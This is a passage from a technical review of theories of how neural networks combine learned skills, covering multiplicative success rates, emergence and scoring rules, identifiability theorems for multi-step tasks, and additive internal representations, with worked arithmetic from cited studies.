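Arora and Goyal never test a skill by itself, so their theory cannot relate success at a combination to success at its parts. A second account holds that a model can carry out a combination as soon as it can reliably carry out each part, with no further learning. Training then has to teach only n skills for the model to carry out all n^k combinations of k skills. This would also explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. The account predicts fairly well when combinations appear, but in several experiments models carried out each part reliably and still failed at the combination.

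### Multiplying the parts

Suppose a task has k parts, each part succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the task succeeds exactly when all its parts do. The task then succeeds with probability p^k.

| Success on each part (p) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97.0% | 95.1% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the score on a single part but multiplies the score on five parts by about 19. The five-part score rises by about 3 percentage points as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and by about 97 as p goes from 0.5 to 1. With 20 parts, the score does not reach 50 per cent until p is about 0.966. Someone who saw only the 20-part score would think that the ability had appeared suddenly.

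Whether the parts fail independently matters less than it may seem. If each of five parts succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the task succeeds 50 per cent of the time when errors never coincide and 90 per cent when they always do. Independent errors give p^k, about 59 per cent. However the errors are related, the success rate is at least 1 − k(1 − p). The more important assumption is that nothing else can go wrong once every part has succeeded.

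### Coloured shapes

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. Training covered four of the eight possible combinations, namely the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The model received its instructions as a code with one digit per property, so it could not fail by misunderstanding language.

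The model learned the training kinds first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw kinds one property away from a training image, such as the large blue triangle. It began to draw the small blue triangle, which is two properties away, suddenly around the 40th pass. Shape and size had been roughly right since the fourth pass, but the model kept drawing in red, the majority colour in training, and got the combination right only once it learned the colour.

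The researchers used three classifiers to estimate the probability that each image had each of the three requested properties. The combined score jumped when they multiplied the probabilities and rose smoothly when they added them. The jump came from their choice to multiply, so it doesn't show that anything inside the network multiplies. The model also drew combinations absent from training once it had learned the slowest property, which is more informative. On photographs of faces, with gender, smile and hair colour as the properties, the order by distance held only partly.

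Okawa and colleagues also give a small model of the timing. If a learner acquires each ability with probability q at every step and never loses it, the chance that it has all k abilities after t steps is

[1 − (1 − q)^t]^k

With q = 0.01, a single ability takes 69 steps to reach an even chance. Five abilities together take 204 steps, and 50 take 427. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of k, so a learner that keeps acquiring abilities should soon be able to combine a great many of them. This very optimistic prediction assumes that combining abilities requires no further learning.

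### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used almost the same formula to argue that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. They were responding to Wei and colleagues' claim that some abilities appear unpredictably in larger models.

If a model doing addition gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, and receives credit only when the whole answer is correct, its score is about p^L. Counting wrong digits instead gives an expected value of L(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. Small tests exaggerate the difference between the two scoring methods. A model with p = 0.3 gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

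Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92 per cent of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise.

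The formula is only an approximation here because errors on neighbouring digits are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. The L digits also mostly require the same skill, whereas the k parts of a combination are different skills. Still, both arguments imply that, for skill combinations, a sudden rise in a score that requires every part to be right is compatible with steady progress on the individual parts, so it is poor evidence of a new mechanism. Such a score can still be the right one to use, since someone who needs the correct sum has no use for an answer with four of its five digits right.

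Some jumps remain under a gentler score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps during training in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced. Berti and colleagues also conclude in their survey that some discontinuities survive a change of metric. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the choice of prompt and averaging over easy and hard questions can also make gradual progress look like a threshold, so these need ruling out along with the scoring rule.

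### Common skills first

The multiplicative account needs a theory of when a model learns each part. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the frequency of the j-th most frequently useful piece is proportional to 1/j^(a+1), for some positive number a, then the excess loss remaining after r pieces is proportional to the total frequency of all the later pieces, which is roughly proportional to 1/r^a. The loss therefore follows a smooth scaling law even though the model learns each piece abruptly.

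Michaud and colleagues checked this on 500 artificial tasks with a small network. Each task is to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits contain an odd number of ones, and a label identifies which task applies. The network learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear for real language. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some words dropped at one particular model size, but on most words it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as several pieces each contributing a little.

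In that interpretation the contributions add up, whereas in a combination they multiply. The derivation of the scaling law is even further from combinations, because it assumes that each prediction needs at most one piece. The theory therefore describes which skills a model has, but not whether it can combine them. If having every part were enough, a model with r of the n skills could perform about (r/n)^k of all k-skill combinations. With half the skills, it could perform 3 per cent of the five-skill combinations, and with 90 per cent of the skills, 59 per cent. The table above gives the same figures, but as success rates on one task rather than shares of combinations. The model could perform each combination once it had learned the rarest skill in it, so random combinations, which usually include a rare skill, would come late.

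Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, calculated when skills emerge in artificial tasks of the same kind. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. As either grows, the other grows faster, so strength stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off. The time before the climb is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. With a = 0.6, the second most common skill takes 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long. After the researchers fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, the model predicted when each of five skills would emerge in another network, although the skills took longer to level off than it predicted.

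Skill strength is a continuous measure, so this fast rise does not come from an all-or-nothing score. But the equations treat every skill separately. Nam and colleagues say that their model cannot capture complex interactions among skills, and a theory of combination has to explain those interactions.

### Skills that wait for other skills

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three equally frequent tasks at once. One task was to determine whether the first two digits of a binary string contained an odd number of ones. Another was to do the same for the third and fourth digits, and the last was to do it for all four. The answer to the four-digit task follows from the answers to the other two. The network made no progress on it until it had mastered both, and then learned it quickly.

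The four-digit task might have come last because it is harder. To check, the researchers replaced it with an equally hard task on four unrelated digits, and the network took far longer to learn that one. This is good evidence that the network made some use of the two smaller skills in the original task, and it is more convincing than the order of learning alone. The experiment also counts against the idea that combining is automatic, because even after both parts had reached perfect accuracy, the network still had to learn the four-digit task from examples of that task.

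Liu and colleagues also found that a skill's frequency only partly predicts when a network learns it. When one of two independent tasks was ten times rarer, it took only about twice as long to learn under Adam, a widely used training method. They explain this by suggesting that skills compete for the network's parameters, so the network can learn a rare skill quickly once it has finished learning a common one. Prerequisites can even reverse the order. In one simulation, the network learned the rarest of three skills first and the most common last, because each later skill depended on the one before it. But the researchers have to specify which skills depend on which, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

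The choice of training method may also explain why the theory of Michaud and colleagues does not match real scaling laws. The theory implies that loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. If the exponent for parameters is 0.35, the exponent for data should be 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula gave 0.37. A version of the theory in which the model learns skills one after another, each taking the same time, predicts equal exponents, which is closer to the refit.

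### When skills become connected

Other theories use the mathematics of random networks, where a small increase in the number of links can suddenly connect most of the points. They predict a threshold in the number of skills learned or connected, regardless of the scoring rule.

Liao and colleagues, who extended Arora and Goyal's skill graph to cover training, imagine a learner that can pick up a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. At first it can use only texts that need a single skill. Each skill it learns may leave another text with only one unknown skill, which it can then learn, and so on. With too few texts this process soon stops, but with slightly more the learner acquires nearly every skill. If texts need three skills on average, the paper's equations give the following results.

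| Training texts per skill | Skills learned | New texts understood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 34% | 14% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 88% |

The threshold is about 1.5 texts per skill when texts need four skills on average, and about 2.5 when they need five. Complex texts therefore make learning harder, because fewer of them have only one unknown skill. Arora and Goyal instead favour complex texts, because in their theorem a larger m spreads a model's errors more evenly. The two results are compatible, since one is about acquiring skills and the other is about a model that already has a low loss. The theory of skill acquisition assumes that reliable parts are sufficient, because its learner understands a new text whenever it has all the skills involved.

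*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Nayak and Varshney, attributes the threshold to the links between skills. Two skills are linked if the training texts show them together often enough and the model has their prerequisites. The crucial assumption is that combining is transitive, meaning that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. Under this assumption, the model can combine any set of skills that are all connected to one another, either directly or through other skills.

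If the graph has S skills and any two are linked with probability 1/S, each skill has about one link on average. Every connected group stays tiny until the average rises above one, when a single giant group forms. Its share of all skills, g, satisfies g = 1 − e^(−dg), where d is the average number of links per skill. A task that needs k skills succeeds with probability at least g^k, because it succeeds whenever all k belong to the giant group. For k = 5, this minimum is 7 per cent at d = 1.5, 32 per cent at d = 2 and 74 per cent at d = 3. Nayak and Varshney add that a task drawing on both basic and advanced skills can pass several thresholds in turn, with plateaus in between.

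This gives a definite answer to how many skill combinations training must contain. For 10,000 skills, an average of three links each means 15,000 linked pairs, out of 50 million possible. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to n, and training can cover all sets of five skills without any examples that combine five. Few theories predict such broad generalisation from so little data, but the prediction depends almost entirely on transitivity, which the paper assumes without testing.

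### Tracking tasks through pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests for the same pattern in real language models during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning parts before the tasks built from them.

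The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. They chained some of these into 38 composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at intervals over up to a trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as having emerged at the first copy that exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

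The order of emergence was similar across models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged .81 over 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was .64. The order was similar even for models trained on quite different mixtures of text and code. But this level of agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When the researchers instead used the point at which a model reached half, or 80 per cent, of its own best score on each task, the average fell to about .5. They defend the fixed threshold by arguing that a weak model can reach half of a poor score without being able to do the task. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which probably raises the agreement somewhat, because some of the hardest tasks were beyond most models.

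In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If success requires every part to succeed, a composite should never emerge before either part. The three composites that emerged before both parts all involved finding a first letter, and the design of the test may explain these results. Giving the first letter of a French translation is easier than producing the whole word, so a model can pass the composite without having mastered translation.

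The multiplicative account predicts the usual order, but this is weak support for it, because composite tasks are harder and would tend to come later even if a model learned each one from scratch. The study has no task like the unrelated four-digit one that Liu and colleagues used to distinguish between the two explanations.

A further result is harder to explain by difficulty alone. For each task, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity while it was answering correctly, producing a list of numbers called a function vector. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. The researchers used this similarity to predict a composite task's whole learning curve from the curves of other tasks, with an average R² of .68 to .84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match in shape). Because the vector comes from correct answers, the method can reconstruct a learning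 curve only once a model can do the task, and it cannot forecast a new ability.

The predictions got worse when the researchers based them only on simple tasks. R² changed little in most models, but the typical error in predicted accuracy rose in all of them, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The curves of simple tasks predicted the shape of a composite task's curve fairly well but its level poorly. The researchers call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks have something in common that their parts lack. The prediction used similarity between tasks and did not multiply the scores of the parts, so it is not a direct test of p^k. The result is still awkward for a theory that explains performance on composite tasks by their parts alone.

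### Reliable parts that do not combine

The main objection to this view is that a model can have every part and still fail to combine them. The model that Zhao and colleagues tested was nearly perfect with one skill and almost always failed with five. Correlated errors cannot explain this, because five parts that each fail 4 per cent of the time would together succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, even if their errors never coincided.

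One way to fix the simple formula is to add a probability that each join between skills succeeds. If five skills need four joins, the scores in that experiment imply that a join succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with two skills, 65 per cent with three, 47 per cent with four and 40 per cent with five, so a constant success rate per join doesn't fit. A constant rate for every pair of skills fits better, because the implied rates are 85, 75, 69 and 69 per cent. This suggests that each skill has to be compatible with all the others. The calculation uses only five numbers and one model, but it shows how much the simple formula leaves out.

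Lake and Baroni's network had learned "jump" but could hardly ever combine it, and Okawa and colleagues produced a similar failure with their shapes by changing the four kinds used for training so that the only small shape was a blue triangle. Every property still appeared in training, but when the researchers asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on large blue triangles did not help, and when the researchers added small circles to the training data, the model learned them at the expense of what it had learned before. The result also goes against transitivity, because the model could not combine small with circle even though training had shown small with blue and blue with circle.

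A defender could reply that this model learned only "small triangle", not "small" as a separate part. That is probably true, and in the original experiment the small red circle differed from the large one only in size, which made size easier to isolate. But the reply changes the theory, because if a part counts as learned only once it works in new combinations, the claim that learned parts combine is true by definition. The question then becomes what kind of training makes a part separable.

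## The view that tasks built from shared steps need few examples

One way to make a step separable is to include it in many different tasks. If training combines "translate into French" with many other steps, a learner has a chance to work out what that step does on its own. Several research groups have proved theorems in which a learner only has to identify the small set of steps that a family of tasks shares, so a few hundred training tasks can be enough for a family of millions. Small transformers trained on random selections of tasks have come fairly close to this. The main doubts are about one of the theorems' assumptions, which nearly amounts to assuming that steps are separable, and about how much of language consists of steps at all.

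### Families of tasks with T steps

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of tasks with T steps, each with D options. A task is a choice of one option for every step, so the family contains D^T tasks. The steps run in order, and each can use the original input and all earlier results.

For example, a task might be to translate an English word into French, then German, then French again, so that "butterfly" becomes "papillon", then "Schmetterling", then "papillon". With ten languages to choose from at each of three steps, there are 1,000 such tasks. If any of n skills can fill each of k positions, D is n and T is k, so there are n^k tasks.

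Nobody tells the learner which task it faces. It receives some worked examples of an unseen task, including the result of every step, and has to infer the options and apply them to a new input. According to the theorem, an ideal learner will identify the unseen task with a probability of at least 98 per cent if it has trained on

N ≥ D ln(100DT)

tasks drawn at random from the family, and if it sees enough examples of each task.

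| Options per step (D) | Steps (T) | Tasks in the family | Training tasks that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 34 million | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 86 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 93 |
| 10 | 20 | 10^20 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10^20 | 1,152 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 10^32 | 159,000 |

Doubling the number of steps squares the number of tasks in the family but adds only D ln 2 to the number of training tasks needed, or about seven when D, the number of options per step, is 10. The number of options matters much more, because each training task shows only one option per step. Showing every option therefore takes at least D tasks, and the theorem's requirement is within a logarithmic factor of that minimum.

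### Why so few tasks are enough

The core of the proof is the coupon-collector problem, in which someone wants a full set of cards and buys packets that each contain one random card. Here the learner collects T sets at once, because every training task supplies one card for each step.

Take a single option at a single step, such as French at the third step. A random task includes it with probability 1/D, so the chance that all N training tasks miss it is

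(1 − 1/D)^N ≤ e^(−N/D)

There are DT pairings of a step with an option. The chance that training misses at least one of them is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one, and that sum is at most DT·e^(−N/D). When N = D ln(100DT), this upper bound equals 1 per cent.

The same calculation works when some options are rarer than others. If the rarest has probability p, it gives N = ln(100DT)/p. Suppose that 10,000 skills follow the usual pattern of word frequencies, in which the hundredth most common is a hundred times rarer than the most common. The rarest skill then fills a given position about once in 98,000 tasks, and the number of training tasks in the last row of the table rises from 159,000 to about 1.6 million, which is still a tiny fraction of the 10^32 possible tasks.

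The rest of the proof concerns recognising the options in a new task. The learner compares candidates two at a time, one step after another, and keeps whichever fits the worked examples better. How many examples it needs depends on c, the smallest total variation distance between two options. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible result, so it runs from 0 for identical options to 1 for options that never agree. With ℓ examples, the chance of preferring the wrong candidate in one comparison is at most e^(−c²ℓ/2). There are at most N candidates at each of T steps, so the total chance of a mistake is at most TN·e^(−c²ℓ/2). This falls to 1 per cent when

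ℓ = 2 ln(100TN) / c²

Adding the 1 per cent chance of a missing option gives the 2 per cent in the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

The number of examples needed rises quickly when two options are hard to tell apart. Suppose a chain of translations included British and American English as separate options that differed on one word in a hundred. Then c would be 0.01, and the formula would require over 200,000 examples to recognise a task. It is strange to require so many, since confusing the two would hardly ever matter.

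The theorem also assumes that the learner has unlimited examples of each training task. Abedsoltan and colleagues provide a second version in which the learner has only s examples of each. It assumes that the learner chooses from a list of H hypotheses about each step, and that every wrong hypothesis is at least a distance r from the truth. This adds a third term, NTH·e^(−r²s/2), to the probability of failure. If r is ½ and there are a million hypotheses per step, a family with D = 15 and T = 7 needs only about 200 examples per training task to keep that term below 1 per cent. The result therefore doesn't require unlimited examples, provided that the wrong hypotheses are easy to rule out.

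The theory's most important assumption, in both versions, is that a wrong hypothesis about a step gives different results from the truth after every possible sequence of earlier steps. For example, the hypothesis "translate into French, but if the previous word was Japanese, translate into German" would fit the training data perfectly if no training chain went from Japanese to French, but it would fail on a new chain that did. The theorem excludes such hypotheses, so a learner that has seen a step in one context can work out how it behaves in all of them.

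In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on only one kind of small shape seems to have learned "small triangle" instead of "small". The theorem excludes hypotheses of this kind. So it shows that a learner can acquire steps from few examples if it already treats them as separable, but it doesn't explain why a neural network would treat them that way.

It also applies to a specially constructed learner, which is given the start and end of each step and checks every hypothesis on its list. A transformer trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss, has neither advantage. Experiments are needed to show whether a transformer can learn from a similar number of tasks.

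### Parity, arithmetic and translation

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on three families of tasks. In the parity family, each task has a hidden set of k positions in a string of binary digits, and the answer is whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. The model writes out a running answer after each hidden position. If the hidden positions are the first, third and fifth, the string 10101 gives 1, then 0, then 1. Each prompt contained 40 examples, and the test used both new tasks and new strings.

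With strings of 15 digits, about 122 training tasks gave over 95 per cent accuracy on unseen tasks for every k from 3 to 7. The number of possible tasks rises from 455 at k = 3 to 6,435 at k = 7, so at k = 7 more than 6,300 of them were new to the model (the paper rounds this to 6,400). The theorem's figures are 127 training tasks for k = 3 and 139 for k = 7. With k fixed at 3 and strings of 10 to 20 digits, training sets proportional to D ln D gave similar accuracy at each length. These results depended on the models giving the running answer, since models that gave only the final answer did little better than chance.

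The experiment does not match the theorem exactly, because the family does not contain all D^T tasks. A set of positions has no order, and the paper's examples always list them from left to right. If all the tasks do so, some options are extremely rare. With k = 7, for example, the first hidden position is the ninth digit in only one of the 6,435 tasks. A random selection of 122 tasks would miss about nine of the 63 possible options on average. Those options would appear in at most about 3.5 per cent of tasks, so a model could fail on all of those tasks and still score over 95 per cent. The experiment therefore supports the weaker but perhaps more useful claim that a model can do well on most of a family without having seen every option.

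The arithmetic tasks apply a hidden sequence of additions and multiplications to a string of binary digits, as in ((b₁ + b₂) × b₃) + b₄. Each step has two options, so 25 steps give 2^25 tasks, or over 33 million. A few hundred training tasks were enough for the transformer. That is more than ten times the theorem's figure of 18 for an ideal learner, but the number grew with T at about the predicted logarithmic rate. The arithmetic test is probably the most convincing of the three, because each step acts on a running total that the model has to carry forward correctly.

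In the translation family, the number of training tasks grew with D as predicted but grew linearly with T instead of logarithmically. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. In the theorem, a learner carries out a step perfectly once it has identified it, whereas a real model makes some errors at every step. These errors build up, as in the previous section, so the error rate per step has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep a longer chain equally reliable. If that rate is inversely proportional to the number of training tasks, the number of tasks has to grow linearly with T. This limits the theorem's prediction that extra steps require almost no additional training tasks.

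Linear growth is still far slower than D^T, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of about a million. But the steps in these chains barely interact. The French for "butterfly" is the same whichever language the word came from, and the prompts labelled every word with its language. The experiment used ten languages and twelve words, so a model could solve every task by reading the list of languages and looking up each word in a table of 120 entries. A million tasks of this kind are much easier to learn than a million tasks whose steps affect one another.

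### Guarantees for other kinds of combination

Other researchers have proved similar results, called identifiability guarantees, for tasks without a sequence of steps. These give conditions under which only one set of parts could have produced the training data, so a model that fits the data must have found those parts or equivalent ones.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied images of two coloured shapes, one of which may partly cover the other. They prove that a model that fits the training images will also be right about every new pair of shapes, under three main conditions. The training images must include every version of each shape, though not every pair. Together they must also show every part of the shape behind, so the shape in front can't always hide the same part. Finally, the model must already have the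 correct rule for combining two shapes into an image.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by training models on images in which one shape varied while the other stayed almost fixed. A model with a separate component for each shape and a built-in rule for overlaying them scored an R² of 0.95 across all pairs of shapes. A single network with the same number of parameters scored 0.95 on images like those in training but −0.50 across all pairs, which is worse than always guessing the average image. The single network did well when trained on random pairs, so the difference came from the built-in rule rather than from capacity. They point out that for language the rule is unknown and a model would have to learn it.

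Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, remove part of that advantage. A "teacher" network creates each task by adding together the weights of a few modules in varying proportions. A "student" network of the same design is trained only on the resulting inputs and outputs, and must learn the modules from them. They prove that if the student fits a number of tasks proportional to the number of modules, it can perform every combination.

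The training tasks must link the modules together as well as include every one. Suppose there are six modules, and training combines 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student will probably fail to combine 1 with 6. The units inside a network have no fixed order, so the student may order them differently for modules 1 to 3 than for modules 4 to 6. If it does, adding weights across the two groups combines the weights of unrelated units. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 makes the order the same for all six modules. The theorem requires three randomly weighted tasks for each of these five pairs, so 15 tasks are enough here.

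This is close to the transitivity that Nayak and Varshney assumed, but here it is proved. The proof depends on modules that combine by adding their weights, and there is no evidence that language skills combine this way. The proof covers combinations of any size, but in the experiments accuracy fell when tasks combined more modules than the student had trained on. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that gradient descent will find the right modules.

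Another condition is that the student must not be much larger than the teacher, because a student with a spare module for every training task could fit each task separately without learning what the tasks share. In the experiments, moderate extra size helped, but a lot of extra size hurt. This would be a problem for language models, which are very large.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) later reported more encouraging results in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They used tasks of the same kind but trained multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with no built-in modules. With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on unseen combinations, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The result held whether the network received the task description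 in words, through examples or in a scrambled code, although some descriptions required a larger network.

They suggest this happens because the general solution is smaller than the memorised one. They prove that a perceptron can approximate any task in the family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially more. If training favours simple solutions, as other work suggests it often does, it should produce the general solution as the family grows. This is a possible reason why a network might avoid hypotheses like the one about Japanese, which the translation theorem simply excludes, but the proof shows only that a small general solution exists, not that training will find it.

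The paper's title can also suggest more than the paper found, because scale helped only when training covered the modules well. Networks did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. A number that grows more slowly than an exponential can still become very large, so the result is much weaker than the roughly D ln D of Abedsoltan and colleagues.

### How much of language comes in steps

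Some writing has the structure the theorem requires. Programs, calculations and recipes proceed by steps that recur in others of the same kind. The internet also contains a huge number of worked solutions that show intermediate results.

A solver still has to decide which earlier result to use next. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, call such decisions routing and treat them as something to learn alongside the skills. For example, someone who derives x = 2y + 1 from one equation has to know how to substitute and also where to put the result in another equation. The step theorem can account for routing by counting each pairing of a skill with an earlier result as a separate option. With 10,000 skills and eight steps, there are at most 80,000 such pairings per step. If all pairings are equally common, this raises the number of training tasks from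 159,000 to about 1.4 million, which is still manageable.

Kong and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, both skills and routing can be recovered from written solutions. One condition is that each choice must show in the written solution. For instance, the line after 2(x + 3) = 14 is x + 3 = 7 if the solver divided first and 2x + 6 = 14 if the solver expanded the bracket. But collections of solutions often give one standard method per problem, so a skill nearly always appears next to the same other skills. It may then be impossible to tell from the data where one skill ends and the next begins.

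The step theorem assumes that training tasks are drawn at random, but writers follow habits. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on chains of functions such as sorting letters and extracting vowels. Models trained to write every intermediate result were almost perfect on chains held out at random, but their accuracy fell as the functions' usual positions in the test chains moved further from those in training. The random test was also lenient, because training included 80 per cent of the chains.

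Many requests have no obvious steps. When someone explains a tax rule in rhyme, each word has to serve both the explanation and the rhyme. If the whole request counts as one step, every combination of skills is a separate option. D is then n^k and T is 1, so the theorem requires more training tasks than there are combinations and offers no saving. The same problem arises in the tests that ask for several rhetorical devices in a short paragraph, because the devices have to share a few sentences.

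A model could restore the steps by writing a plain explanation and then turning it into verse. The second step would have to work on any explanation, including one about a subject the model had never seen in verse. The theorem assumes this generality, but a model has to learn it from the verse in its training text.

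## The view that models represent the parts separately

The theorems about shared steps do not explain why a network would treat a part as the same thing wherever it occurs. One proposed explanation is that the network gives each part its own direction or slot in its internal activity. A new combination would then be a new sum of familiar parts, and whatever the network does with familiar sums may work on it too. Researchers have found such codes in both vision and language models, but there is much less evidence that these codes explain models' success on new combinations.

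### Codes that add

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector or a representation. In a language model the list usually has thousands of entries. A representation is linear, or additive, if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each part, so that

vector(red circle) = vector(red) + vector(circle)

Here is an additive code for three colours and three shapes, using only two numbers per vector.

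| | Circle (1, −1) | Square (2, −2) | Triangle (3, −3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Green (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (5, −1) |
| Blue (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (5, 1) | (6, 0) |

Suppose that training leaves out the red triangle, the green circle and the blue square. The other six combinations are enough to work out all three. Going from a green square to a green triangle adds (1, −1), so going from a red square to a red triangle must add the same. That puts the red triangle at (3, −1) + (1, −1) = (4, −2), as in the table.

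The colour and shape directions in this code are also orthogonal, meaning at right angles, because multiplying the matching entries of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and adding the results gives zero. Orthogonality makes the parts easy to read separately. Adding the two numbers in any cell gives 2, 4 or 6 depending only on the colour, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2, 4 or 6 depending only on the shape.

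Five well-chosen combinations would have been enough, such as every red shape and every circle. In general, k attributes with n values each have n^k combinations, but k(n − 1) + 1 of them can determine an additive code completely. For 10,000 skills in eight positions, that is 79,993 combinations out of 10^32. If language models stored skills this way, that would explain how training could cover so many combinations, at least as far as storage is concerned.

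### Image networks that learn to add

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image network to name two attributes of each picture, such as colour and shape. In the basic test, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in two combinations during training, as in the example above. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen ones. This range evidently describes the attributes on which the networks did badly, since accuracy on at least one attribute in each dataset fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

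One likely reason is that shape helps predict colour in the training data. If green circles never appear there, a circle is evidence that the object isn't green. A network that uses shape as a clue to colour will do well in training and then get green circles wrong.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that more varied data helps but that more data alone does not. Accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent when they used four times as many images. This evidence about quantity is weaker than it seems, because each value in that experiment appeared in only one combination. If every circle is red and everything red is a circle, a network cannot learn from the labels to tell colour from shape, however many images it sees.

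There is better evidence that variety in the training data helps. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when each attribute had more values and the dataset stayed the same size, and also when the values stayed the same and training covered more of the possible combinations. When training included under about 10 per cent of combinations, the networks' internal vectors did not reliably encode the attributes. At intermediate percentages, a simple classifier could read both attributes from the vectors, but the encoding was not yet neatly additive. Above about 75 per cent, it was close to additive and orthogonal, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90 per cent on most datasets.

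Uselis and colleagues also prove that, if a code is exactly additive, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. The proof requires the vectors for the values to span 2n − 1 dimensions, which is five for three values (the two-number code above has only two). They acknowledge that a network can't meet this requirement if it is too small for the number of values. The combinations also have to link all the values together. If red and green appear only with circles and squares, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars, each value appears in two combinations, but nothing determines how the two groups relate. The modules that Schug and colleagues studied failed to combine for much the same reason.

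The proof and the experiment are about different stages of learning. With ten values per attribute, the proof shows that a classifier needs 20 of the 100 combinations to use an additive code, but the networks in the experiment needed more than 75 to develop one. If language models needed to see three-quarters of all skill combinations before their codes became additive, the theory would explain nothing about the remaining 10^32 combinations.

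Pretraining on varied data may make this easier. Uselis and colleagues took several pretrained vision models, including CLIP, estimated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations containing it, and used these vectors to classify the unseen combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one attribute, though no model was close to perfect on every attribute. So these models had partly additive codes, even though large image collections leave out most pairings of nouns and adjectives.

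None of this shows that the additive code caused the success. Variety in training made the code more additive and also raised accuracy, but these could be independent effects. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such codes are necessary, but again for vision models.

### What a sum cannot do

Having separate vectors for the parts isn't sufficient either. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out which tasks kernel models can solve when they start with a representation that already separates the parts. Kernel models keep their representation fixed and learn only how much weight to give each piece of it. Their output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Very wide neural networks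 behave like this under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

They prove that such a model can only add up values for the parts, and for the combinations of parts, that it saw in training. With two parts, a and b, its output on a training example has the form

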